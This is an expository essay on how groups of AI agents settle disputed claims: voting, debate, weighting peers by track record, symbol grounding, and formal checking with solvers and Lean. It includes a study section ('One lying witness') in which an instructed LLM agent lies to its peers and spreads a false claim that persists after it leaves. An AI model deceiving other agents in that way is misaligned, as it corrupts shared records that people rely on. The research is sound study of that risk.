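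The agents could instead vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion. This gives up the equal treatment of propositions and changes how often the group is right. Suppose three agents are each right about each premise 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the plant did break the limit, a vote on the premises detects this about 61% of the time, compared with about 49% for a direct vote on the conclusion. But if the limit applied and the mean was below 50, the vote on the premises wrongly reports a breach about 17% of the time, compared with about 11% for the direct vote. Choosing between the methods requires deciding how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed breach, which the group can't determine from the agents' votes about March.

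### Letting the agents talk

In many systems, the agents discuss a question before they vote. An agent that knows about the recalibration can then tell the others. But agents can also adopt each other's mistakes during discussion, which makes their votes less independent.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested this on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents, mostly in teams of three, had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. Each agent first proposed a full solution. The team then debated one character at a time, and each agent could revise its answer before the final vote.

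After the debate, the share of four-character puzzles that the group solved rose from 17.3% to 69.3%, and the share of eight-character puzzles rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Part of the improvement may be due to the protocol, which let a supervising model such as GPT-5 break ties.

The starting figures are also surprisingly low. Before the debate, the average agent solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, about twice as many as the vote did. Wu and colleagues often combined one strong model with weaker ones, which probably outvoted it in many cases where it had the solution. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

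Stronger agents were more likely to abandon a wrong majority for the right answer. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved to the right answer in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but Wu and colleagues found that they had the strongest positive association with the group's final accuracy. Letting agents see each other's confidence or adding a second pass of debate made no significant difference. The puzzles have definite solutions that agents can check by reasoning alone, so agents may do worse on a question like the March mean, which they can't check that way.

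*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) introduced a benchmark for the "Mandela effect", in which a group comes to share a false memory of a verifiable fact. Nearly all the agents tested were highly vulnerable to it, especially when agents with assigned roles told the false version as a story, and when the subject was ambiguous or specialised. The paper proposes defences through prompts and changes to the model. The agents in the plant case would probably do no better, since a dispute about sensor calibration is both specialised and ambiguous.

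### One lying witness

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the plant case. It used 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each saw part of the story and had to determine where the object ended up. No agent saw every move, but together they always had enough information to answer.

The agents voted privately at five points: before hearing from anyone else, after reading one another's testimony, and after each of three rounds of public discussion. They could also vote "unknown". Yan and colleagues ran every story with teams of five copies of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, for 360 runs in all.

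They then repeated the 360 runs with one change. In each story, two agents had seen where the object ended up. One of them, the key witness, now lied and claimed that the object was in its previous location, while the other stayed honest. In a third of the stories, the key witness invented an extra move. In another third it claimed to have watched for longer than it had, and in the rest it presented an old report as a recent one.

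The results exclude the key witness's own vote. When every agent was honest, at least three of the other four chose the right location in 72.50% of runs. When the key witness lied, this fell to 14.17%. About half of the failures ended in a majority for the false location, and about half in no agreement or a majority for "unknown". All three models did much worse when the witness lied, and Grok-4.5 went from the best results to the worst, dropping 79.17 percentage points.

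About 85% of the final gap between the honest and dishonest runs had appeared once the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. The discussion then strengthened the testimony's effect. It raised the proportion of correct majorities by 10.83 percentage points in the honest runs, and the proportion of majorities for the false location by 15.83 points in the dishonest runs.

The three agents who had not seen the end of the story mentioned the two witnesses' testimony about equally often, so they had not simply overlooked the honest witness. But 70.7% of their statements adopted the liar's version and 25.4% the honest witness's. Among agents whose statements drew on both, fewer than 45% voted for the right location.

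Yan and colleagues also tested whether the liar had to keep talking to mislead the others. In runs using only GPT-5.5, they removed the key witness after the initial testimony. When it left without testifying, the other four agents still reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories (77.5%), so they usually didn't need its evidence. When it made one false statement before leaving, they reached a correct majority in only 30.8%. In the last round, 197 honest agents still accepted the false location, and some had taken it from other honest agents' messages rather than from the original testimony. Removing an unreliable agent therefore doesn't remove its claims, and it wouldn't remove copies already in a shared record.

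Adding observers with no evidence of their own had a mixed effect. When three observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a majority for the false location 18 times, compared with 51 for the participants, but were right about as often. When observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. Yan and colleagues conclude that observers made the groups more uncertain without making them better at finding the truth. The added uncertainty could still be useful for a record that can leave a claim undecided.

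There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Yan and colleagues set the amount of reasoning before answering to low for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 and turned it off for DeepSeek-v4-pro, and agents that reasoned for longer might notice more of the inconsistencies. Believing the liar also may not always have been a mistake in reasoning. If one witness reports a later move and another doesn't, an agent with no reason to suspect a lie might sensibly conclude that the other witness had already left. The lie did in fact do the most harm in stories with an invented move.

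### When debate beats a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, ask when discussion should be expected to beat a simple vote. They start from an earlier theoretical result that if agents exchange answers without favouring the correct one, its expected share of support stays the same from round to round, so discussion gives no advantage on average. Debate can help only if something makes agents more likely to move towards the truth than away from it.

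An invented example illustrates how Zhao and colleagues account for the gain from debate. Suppose four agents answer 100 questions and their vote is right on 70. On another 15, at least one agent had the right answer but was outvoted, and on the last 15 no agent had it. If debate recovers 6 of the outvoted answers, finds 1 that no agent had proposed, and overturns 4 that the vote had right, the net gain is 3. If it overturns 8, the group would have done better without debate. Zhao and colleagues call the 15 outvoted answers recoverable headroom. Agents that all make the same mistakes have little of it.

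One way to create more room for improvement is to make many slightly altered copies of a small language model and select four that tend to get different questions right. Over five runs, teams chosen this way beat ordinary debate by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points with Qwen3-4B and by 1.0 to 2.0 points with OLMo3-7B.

The agents also need a way to recognise a correct minority answer. Zhao and colleagues represent this as "verification" evidence that adds to the number of agents supporting an answer. If three agents say 48 and one says 52, and the agents had no prior leaning, 52 wins only if the evidence gives it an advantage worth more than two supporters. Verification here is part of a mathematical model of how agents weigh evidence, and no separate program checks the answers.

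To test whether agents respond to evidence, Zhao and colleagues kept the proposed answers fixed and varied what the other agents wrote. Three short messages supporting the correct answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. Conformity alone could explain that increase, but they also compared correct and incorrect arguments of equal length after removing every mention of the answer. The correct arguments moved both models further towards the right answer on both sets of questions. So these models responded to the content of an argument, not only to how many agents agreed with it.

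This didn't always improve results. On one set of mathematics problems, all four OLMo teams had correct answers that the vote had missed, yet they scored lower after debating. Zhao and colleagues say their results don't show that debate is generally better than voting.

Another approach is to make agents argue opposite sides. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateCV, a system in which one agent defends a claim and another attacks it, using the same evidence. A third agent, the moderator, decides when to stop and gives the verdict. In one example, the claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. A single model called the evidence conflicting because some sources had the date 27 October. In the debate, one side argued that "confirmed" could refer to the day she took up her duties, and the moderator replied that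 the claim was about the confirmation itself. The agents in the plant case could usefully debate the meaning of "exceed" in the same way.

In a test on 500 real claims, better evidence improved accuracy much more than debate did. With the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, DebateCV was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a single model trained for the task. When software retrieved the evidence, the scores were 72.0% and 70.2%.

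It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the debate itself. With no evidence, DebateCV still scored 65.0% against 57.6% for the single model, a larger gap than in either of the other tests. If debate worked mainly by improving how agents examine evidence, the gap should have been smallest there. The moderator's training may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues trained it on debates paired with verdicts from human fact-checkers. Before training, it gave neutral verdicts too often and wrongly called the evidence conflicting at a rate of 26.2%, which fell to 1.5% afterwards. The agents' arguments were therefore not enough on their own, and the system also needed a moderator trained on human verdicts.

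### Weighting agents by their track record

Instead of judging arguments, an agent could give more weight to peers who have been right before. If voters are independent and their accuracy is known, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets about 0.85. One 90% voter should therefore outweigh two 70% voters but not three.

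Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that language models don't readily use their peers' track records. The researchers gave small models the answers of two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. In some tests, they then made the previously reliable peer wrong and the other right. A model that relied on the track record should have done much worse in those tests. In most cases accuracy changed by less than 11 points, so the models were apparently judging the current answers and mostly ignoring the past. The models still depended heavily on their peers. When both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, even though it could see the peers' reasoning.

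As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the task in two. The agent first sees only the past questions and its peers' answers, and writes a short profile of how reliable each peer is. It then receives this profile, the new question and the peers' new answers. Because it can't see the new answers while writing the profile, it can't simply favour whichever peer looks most convincing now.

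This often worked well, particularly when three of four peers gave plausible but deliberately wrong answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 47.5% to 67.5% when it saw only its peers' answers, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 90% to 100%. But that test had only 40 questions, so Gemini's improvement came from four questions, and the other main test had 90. Every test included one strong peer, and models that already knew as much as that peer gained little or nothing.

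The history contained past questions and answers but didn't show which answers were correct, so the agent had to judge that itself. The researchers trained the smaller models to do this by rewarding the agent when it named the peer they knew to be reliable. For past emissions disputes, there may be no one who knows which agents were reliable and can train the orchestrator in this way.

A good track record also makes an agent more dangerous when it starts to fail. When Zhou and colleagues had the trusted peer give a wrong answer to the current question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. They name peers that later fail or become compromised as a risk of the method. If a sensor had been accurate for years and began to drift in March, its good record would count in favour of the 52.

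## What symbolic grounding means

The orchestrator could check the claim about the plant against an anchor, meaning something independent of what the agents say, instead of relying on their votes or reputations. People often call a claim "grounded" if it passes such a check. But they use the word for three different things, and a claim can have one kind of grounding without the others.

### Three uses of one word

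The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols come to be about things in the world rather than only about other symbols. The "52" in the sensor agent's report is about the plant's gas because that gas reaches the sensor, software converts the sensor's signal into a number, and the system's builders use that number as a measure of emissions. If someone had installed the sensor in a neighbouring plant's chimney by mistake, the report would still contain a 52, but the number would be about the neighbour's gas.

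Symbolic grounding means translating a claim into a formal language and checking it against stated premises by fixed rules. For the plant, this could mean deriving "the plant broke its limit" from a figure for March and a formal version of the permit. Factual grounding means tying a claim to recorded data or an identified source. The figure of 48 is factually grounded because anyone can find it in the contractor's report.

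The contractor's figure may be easy to trace and still be wrong. A derivation from a mean of 52 to a breach is valid even if the sensor is in the wrong chimney. Even a correctly placed sensor may send its figures to a record that doesn't store their source.

### The parts of a symbolic anchor

A symbolic anchor needs a vocabulary, a stock of premises, rules of inference, and a translation from ordinary language. In a simple version for the plant, the vocabulary has names for the plant and for March. It also has a function, *mean*, that gives a plant's mean emissions in a month, and a predicate, *Breach*, that applies when a plant breaks its limit in a month. The premises are:

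1. *mean*(plant, March) = 52
2. For every plant *p* and month *m*, if *mean*(*p*, *m*) > 50, then *Breach*(*p*, *m*)

The rules let the system apply a general statement to a particular case, do arithmetic, and infer B from A and "if A, then B". They yield *Breach*(plant, March), which the translation pairs with the sentence "The plant broke its emission limit in March". A solver or proof checker can apply the rules mechanically. Different people and programs would probably supply the four parts.

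| Part | In the plant case | Likely supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | *mean*, *Breach*, names for the plant and the month | The engineer who designs the record |
| Premises | A figure for March | The sensor agent or the contractor |
| | A formal limit | The regulator who wrote the permit, and whoever interprets "exceed" |
| Rules of inference | Logic and arithmetic | Logicians, through the author of the checking program |
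| Translation | From English sentences to formulas | A language model or a person |

The engineer's influence through the choice of vocabulary is easy to overlook. If the vocabulary has only monthly means, nobody can state the single-day reading of the permit or prove anything from it. The vocabulary also has no term for sensor error, so the inspector can't enter what she knows. The engineer could add a term *e* for how much too high the sensor read on each day before 20 March, and replace the first premise with *mean*(plant, March) = 52 − 19*e*/31. The system would then derive a breach only if somebody also supplied a premise putting *e* below about 3.3.

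### What the formulas are about

The same derivation would work if "plant" named a particular lorry, *mean* gave its average speed over a month, and *Breach* applied to lorries that had broken a company speed rule. A proof checker treats both cases identically because it works only on the shapes of the formulas. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the same point about first-order logic, a standard formal language. Translating a sentence into it replaces one set of symbols with another, and the new symbols don't carry meaning on their own either.

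Recording a claim's source, like checking the claim formally, does not establish that its words refer to the right things. Margalit and colleagues' memory format includes provenance, and Cuadros and colleagues require inspectable evidence before a claim enters shared memory. Either requirement could lead a reader to the contractor's report without showing whether "emissions" there refers to gas leaving the chimney or to gas that the contractor sampled before it reached a filter.

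The assumption is sometimes harmless, as in the knights-and-knaves puzzles that Wu and colleagues used. A knight there is by definition someone who always tells the truth, so the word doesn't have to be matched to a real person. But the plant's emissions exist however they are defined, so something has to connect the word "emissions" to the gas.

### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary marks that are combined by explicit rules based only on the marks' shapes, and that people can systematically interpret as meaningful. He asks how the meaning could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the people who interpret it.

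Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You would look up one unknown word, find several others, look those up, and never reach one you understood. Harnad thinks this is difficult but possible, since cryptologists decipher ancient languages by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. But if you had to learn Chinese as your first language this way, you would have nothing to connect the entries to, even with access to everything ever written in Chinese, and Harnad thinks you could never succeed.

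Harnad builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows rules to write convincing replies to Chinese messages without understanding any Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic AI. The dictionary argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to language models, which are neural networks. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), part of which is a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad discusses these models and distinguishes direct grounding, through senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. The plant's sensor responds directly to the gas, while the letter-drafting agent has only text about it.

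Harnad's proposed solution starts from perception. A system first forms internal copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and can use them to tell one thing from another. From these copies it extracts the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback, and the name "horse" attaches to whatever has them. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" together, and could recognise a zebra from that definition without ever having seen one.

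A system with well-grounded symbols can still make false claims. A person who knows what "horse" means may mistake a distant cow for one, and a sensor in the correct chimney may read 3 units too high. Grounding in Harnad's sense determines what a claim is about, but the claim still has to be checked.

Some roboticists reject the symbol grounding problem. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls it ill-posed because it inherits from early AI the idea that a symbol system is designed first and then connected to the world. That may be a fair criticism of theories of the mind, but a symbolic anchor is built that way, so the problem still applies to it.

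Harnad adds that, strictly speaking, the problem arises only for models of the mind. An automated dictionary can do its job without its symbols having meaning of their own. The same is true of a shared record, whose terms can get their meaning from people as long as those people connect them to the right things.

### Meaning that the designer supplies

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) that Harnad's solution also relies on meanings supplied by people. They propose a test, the zero semantical commitment condition, which requires an artificial agent to develop the meanings of its symbols itself, with none built in at the start or supplied later by someone who already understands the symbols. The agent may have sensors, memory and learning algorithms, provided that these don't already contain meaning.

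They imagine a robot that watches the world through a camera and arrives at the category "quadruped animal". If its neural network learned from examples people had labelled, the people supplied the category. If it learned without labels, its designers still built in biases and feature detectors, and someone has to check whether the groups it found make sense. Letting one horse stand for all horses doesn't help, because something would still have to determine that its four legs matter and its white coat doesn't.

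Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals and concluded that all failed. In one that came close to avoiding a teacher, a robot records its distance from an object at regular intervals and plots distance against time. Similar plots correspond to similar actions, such as chasing or escaping, so the robot seems to get categories from its own experience. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the programmer supplied the coordinate system and the conventions for interpreting it.

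If a coordinate system counts as meaning supplied from outside, it is hard to see what could pass Taddeo and Floridi's test. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can, including Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution. Taddeo and Floridi do allow that a system can fail the test and still work in practice.

For a shared record, passing the test might even be a disadvantage. The regulator needs "emission limit" to mean what it means in the permit, and an agent that had worked out its own meaning from scratch would be less useful. But Taddeo and Floridi's question about where each meaning came from still matters. In the simple anchor above, the engineer defined *mean* as an average over months, and so chose between the two readings of "exceed" before any agent made a claim.

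### Agents that settle their own words

The AI researcher Luc Steels (2008) argues in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that agents don't need a designer to supply their meanings. He calls a symbol grounded if there is a method, such as a classifier that works on sensor data, for deciding whether its concept applies to an object. By that standard, the robot Shakey had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its designers had decided what counted as "big" or a "pyramid". Steels concludes that agents have to create their own distinctions and words, and that they need a task that makes some distinctions worth drawing.

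He supplies the task in the form of a language game. In the colour version, one round goes as follows:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. Chance determines which is the speaker and which the hearer.
2. The speaker picks a sample and finds a colour category that distinguishes it from the others.
3. The speaker utters its name for that category.
4. The hearer retrieves the category that it associates with the name, works out which sample fits, and points to it.
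5. The round succeeds if the speaker agrees that this is the sample it had picked.

When communication fails, the parties can adjust their words or their categories. Steels gives the example of someone who asks for the wine and gets the vinegar. Both people learn that the bottles can look alike and become more careful about telling them apart. He considers the robots' symbols grounded if the robots succeed more often as they play.

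Steels's *The Talking Heads experiment* describes a larger experiment, run from 1999 to 2001, in which agents moved over the internet between sites in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London and elsewhere, and played games about the scenes in front of them. The agents created a shared vocabulary, though people could also join in and influence it. Steels doesn't expect the categories behind such words ever to match exactly between individuals, but they only have to be close enough for the individuals to communicate and act together.

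The agents in these games learn to use words the same way, but they can still disagree about the facts. Suppose the sensor agent and an agent working for the contractor played with lists of numbers until both reliably used "over" for the ones above 50. They would still disagree about whether March was over 50, because one has 52 for that month and the other has 48. But the games would have helped them see that they disagree about the number and not about the word.

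Agents can also succeed at the game while sharing an error. Two agents that read the same badly calibrated sensor could agree on every day they call "over" and still be wrong about several of them. The speaker judges whether a round succeeds, so the game doesn't check the agents' agreement against anything outside the pair.

Names don't need an outside check. If everyone in a population calls a colour "bolu", then "bolu" is its name there, much as the scorer's ruling is the score in Hart's imagined game. But agreement can't make the March mean 48. "Exceed" is less clear. The agents could settle on the monthly reading for their own purposes, but what the permit means also depends on the regulator and the courts, who weren't part of that agreement. Steels sets aside words like "holy water", whose cultural meanings perception can't ground, and the legal sense of "exceed" seems closer to those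 than to "red".

Critics also deny that the games solve Harnad's problem. In *Language and the game of life*, a 2005 commentary on the colour simulations, Harnad objects that language is more than naming. He thinks it evolved because it let people learn new categories through instruction, as with the zebra, instead of by trial and error. Taddeo and Floridi argue that a similar guessing game, used by Paul Vogt, presupposes players whose symbols already have meaning. They say that giving the Chinese dictionary to more people doesn't help any of them learn Chinese.

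### A claimed proof that no fixed judge can finish the job

Steels's agents can keep adjusting their words for as long as they play. In the September 2025 preprint *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, Zhangchi Liu claims to prove that grounding has to be open-ended and that no fixed judging procedure can complete it. This would matter for symbolic anchors, since their rules are usually fixed.

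Liu represents a language as a set of symbols, a function that lists which symbols appear in each symbol's definition, and a set *G* of symbols connected directly to experience. A symbol is "groundable" if following the definitions from it leads to at least one member of *G*. For example, if the definition of "breach" uses "emission", the definition of "emission" uses "sensor reading", and "sensor reading" is in *G*, then "breach" is groundable. Whether a claim is groundable does not depend on whether it is true. "The March mean was 52" and its denial use the same terms, so if one is groundable, the other should be too.

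The argument begins with a system in which *G* is empty. The definitions imply that nothing in such a system is groundable, which restates Harnad's point about the dictionary. Liu also claims that the system can't give a complete and consistent account of which of its sentences are groundable. He relies on the diagonal lemma, a standard theorem that lets a sufficiently rich formal system construct sentences that in effect describe themselves. One such sentence amounts to "This sentence is not groundable". The system can prove it, and Liu calls the result a "rupture" between proof and meaning. The result may be odd, but it isn't a contradiction. The system could classify every sentence as "not groundable", and its account would be complete, consistent and correct.

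Liu next gives the system a finite, nonempty set *G* and constructs a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is not groundable by *G*". He argues that if the sentence were groundable, the system would prove its denial and so be inconsistent. But a system is inconsistent only if it proves both a sentence and its denial, and here it proves only the denial. The sentence could be groundable and false. Liu models this step on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which uses the sentence "This sentence is not provable". If the system could prove Gödel's sentence, it could also prove the denial, which would be a contradiction. Liu's argument doesn't produce this contradiction, because being groundable doesn't make a sentence provable.

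The appendix contains a smaller error. Liu assumes that if a program can decide which symbols appear directly in a definition, it can also decide which appear indirectly. This can fail with infinitely many symbols, because the search through definitions may never end. He could fix this by requiring a finite vocabulary, but the main gap would remain.

Liu then asks whether a system could deduce how to extend its own grounding. He is right that a system can't deduce information it doesn't have. An agent can't work out what the technician measured on 20 March from the permit and the existing reports, although a rule could make it fetch the log. Liu also argues that no general rule could connect every provable but ungrounded sentence to something already in *G*, because the rule would make the sentence "This sentence is not groundable by *G*" groundable, and so falsify something the system had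 proved. But even if the system had proved that sentence, the proof concerned the definitions before the rule changed them. Similarly, an agent doesn't contradict itself if it establishes that the record has no entry for March and then adds one.

Finally, Liu adds a separate judge, a fixed algorithm that inspects the system and decides which symbols to connect to what. He treats the system and the judge as one larger fixed system and applies his earlier result about finite *G*, so the gap in that result carries over. His judge also receives no new observations, but a system with fixed rules can keep learning if it does receive them. For example, the rule "enter the figure from the most recently calibrated sensor" produces different entries when the emissions differ. Liu's conclusion that grounding is "non-algorithmic" therefore doesn't follow. Harnad was already sceptical of such arguments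 in 1990, when he called Gödel's results largely irrelevant to modelling the mind.

A companion preprint, Liu's *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025), repeats the argument with a different definition of grounding. It treats a "world" as a string of binary digits, which a system grounds by producing it from a much shorter description. Several of the results are standard mathematics, such as the proofs that fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 digits and that no program can find the shortest description of every string.

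Liu also uses Chaitin's theorem that a formal system can never prove that a particular string's shortest description is longer than a certain length. Liu takes this as a limit on finding hidden regularities. But finding a regularity means showing that a short description exists, and anyone who has one can show this by running it to produce the string.

The larger problem is the idea that grounding is compression. If the plant's sensor broke and reported 52 every hour, its log would compress to almost nothing, even though the numbers would no longer be connected to the gas. A working sensor in a turbulent chimney might produce a log that hardly compresses at all.

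## Formal logic as the arbiter

The simple anchor for the plant derived a breach from a mean of 52 and a formal version of the permit. To use logic as an arbiter, the orchestrator needs a procedure that returns a verdict on any claim an agent makes. In most current systems, a language model translates the claims into formal logic and a separate program does the reasoning. For example, the 2023 system *LINC* used a language model to translate premises and conclusions into first-order logic, then passed them to an external theorem prover.

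### From a sentence to a verdict

The program is often an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. A typical procedure runs as follows:

1. A person or a language model writes the governing rules as formulas.
2. A language model translates the claim, separating the facts it takes for granted from the conclusion it draws.
3. The solver adds the denial of the conclusion to the rules and facts, and searches for values that make everything true. If there are none, the conclusion follows.
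4. Otherwise, the solver searches again with the conclusion in place of its denial. If there are no such values, the claim contradicts the rules and facts.
5. If both searches succeed, the rules and facts don't settle the claim. The two sets of values show what it depends on.

(If the premises contradict each other, both searches fail, so a system has to test for that first.)

For the plant, let *e*₁ to *e*₃₁ be the emissions on each day of March, with every day counting equally. The two readings of "shall not exceed 50" are then:

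- Monthly mean: *Breach* if and only if (*e*₁ + … + *e*₃₁)/31 > 50
- Any single day: *Breach* if and only if *e*₁ > 50 or *e*₂ > 50 or … or *e*₃₁ > 50

The table shows the verdicts on "The plant broke its emission limit in March". The third row covers the case where the contractor's report also lists a value of 60 for 14 March.

| Premises about March | Monthly mean | Any single day |
|---|---|---|
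| The mean was 52 | Follows | Follows |
| The mean was 48 | Contradicts | Not settled |
| The mean was 48, with 60 on 14 March | Contradicts | Follows |

In the second row, the solver finds one set of daily values with a breach (one day at 60 and the other thirty at 47.6) and another without one (every day at 48). In the third row, the same data give opposite verdicts, neither caused by a solver error.

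The words "if and only if" also matter. Under the earlier version of the anchor, a mean above 50 was a breach, but a lower mean was not necessarily compliant, so a mean of 48 would leave the claim unsettled. An engineer could easily write one version while meaning the other.

A verdict of "follows" means only that the argument is valid, so the conclusion is true if the premises as formalized are true. The premises may still be false, and the formulas may not mean what the permit and the agents' sentences mean. The two verdicts in the third row are compatible as long as each keeps its definition of *Breach*. If the orchestrator stores only the word "breach" or "compliant", it loses the definition under which that verdict was correct.

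### Lean and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is a favourable case for this kind of arbiter because checking whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on physical measurements. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Large and complicated programs may help to find a proof, but a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's rules, the definitions, and whatever axioms the proof uses. If one of the search programs has a bug, or a language model invents a lemma, the kernel should reject the faulty proof.

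A reader has to trust the proof checker's kernel and the axioms, and has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, but she doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Lean also lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten longstanding problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry". That rules out one kind of gap, but an author can also assume a statement without proof by declaring it as an extra axiom, so a careful reader uses Lean to list the axioms behind each theorem.

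A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts, but not all, came with Lean versions of their proofs, and OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

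Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalization. The count is 719 because OpenAI removed three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. A proof checker catches mistakes like sign errors, but only if someone has formalized the proof.

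Even for the formalized results, a Lean check doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes, so mathematicians still have to judge that. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this wasn't an endorsement of the proofs. A shared record that listed all 722 as "proved" wouldn't distinguish proofs that a kernel had checked from those backed only by the model's output.

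### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can pass the kernel without answering the question people had in mind. This can be hard to notice, as shown by the history of Erdős problem 124, one of hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told a forum for Lean users that Aristotle, an AI system built by Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean "all by itself". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that collects Erdős's problems, then checked the statement against the sources.

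Bloom found that the proof was correct and that it solved a problem Erdős had posed. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and the Lean proof did not seem to apply to it. The easier one, which Aristotle solved, appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version there too and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation.

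The formal statement matched something Erdős wrote, but not the question in the original paper, so this isn't a clear case of a bad translation. "Problem 124 has been solved" is true on one reading and false on the other, much like "The plant broke its emission limit". The kernel could not detect this ambiguity, because it was in the phrase "problem 124" and not in any formula.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. The system combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, and its final output was a Lean proof. Sothanaphan translated the proof into ordinary mathematics so that more people could understand it. Such translations also help with checking, since a mathematician who doesn't know Lean can compare them with the original question.

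In other tests the mismatch was plainly an error. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a self-published evaluation, tested Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle produced a complete, machine-checked proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formalizations stated the problem correctly. In about a third of cases, it had proved a different theorem. Checking only whether Lean accepted the proofs would have missed these errors. This is one person's evaluation of one system, so the rate may not carry over to others.

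Suppose an agent makes the small mistake of representing a plant's emissions as natural numbers when it defines compliance as 50 minus the mean being at least zero. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result never goes below zero, so 50 − 52 equals 0. Lean would then accept a proof that the plant complied in March, and in every other month, whatever it emitted.

One precaution is to settle the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. Epoch AI does this in a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems, and a public repository contains the Lean statement of each. A system that writes its own statement can end up with an easier one, as Aristotle's results suggest. Publishing the statement lets many people look for mistakes before anyone knows the machine's answer. The regulator could likewise publish a formal version of the permit before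 the March figures arrive.

### Amazon's policy checker

Most organisations want to check claims against rules written in ordinary language. Amazon sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, almost all of them at Amazon Web Services, reports more recent results. Amazon therefore evaluated its own product, on a dataset that it has not made public.

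The service has two parts. The first uses language models to turn a policy document into a list of variables and logical rules, called a policy model, which experts can inspect and correct. The second checks a chatbot's answer. Several language models translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests these against the policy model.

An and colleagues illustrate it with a park's admission policy. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Entry costs $50, less 25% in the low season, which is $37.50. Her 40% discount lowers this to $22.50, but a $10 processing fee and then 10% tax raise it to $35.75. That is more than she has, so the chatbot seems to be right.

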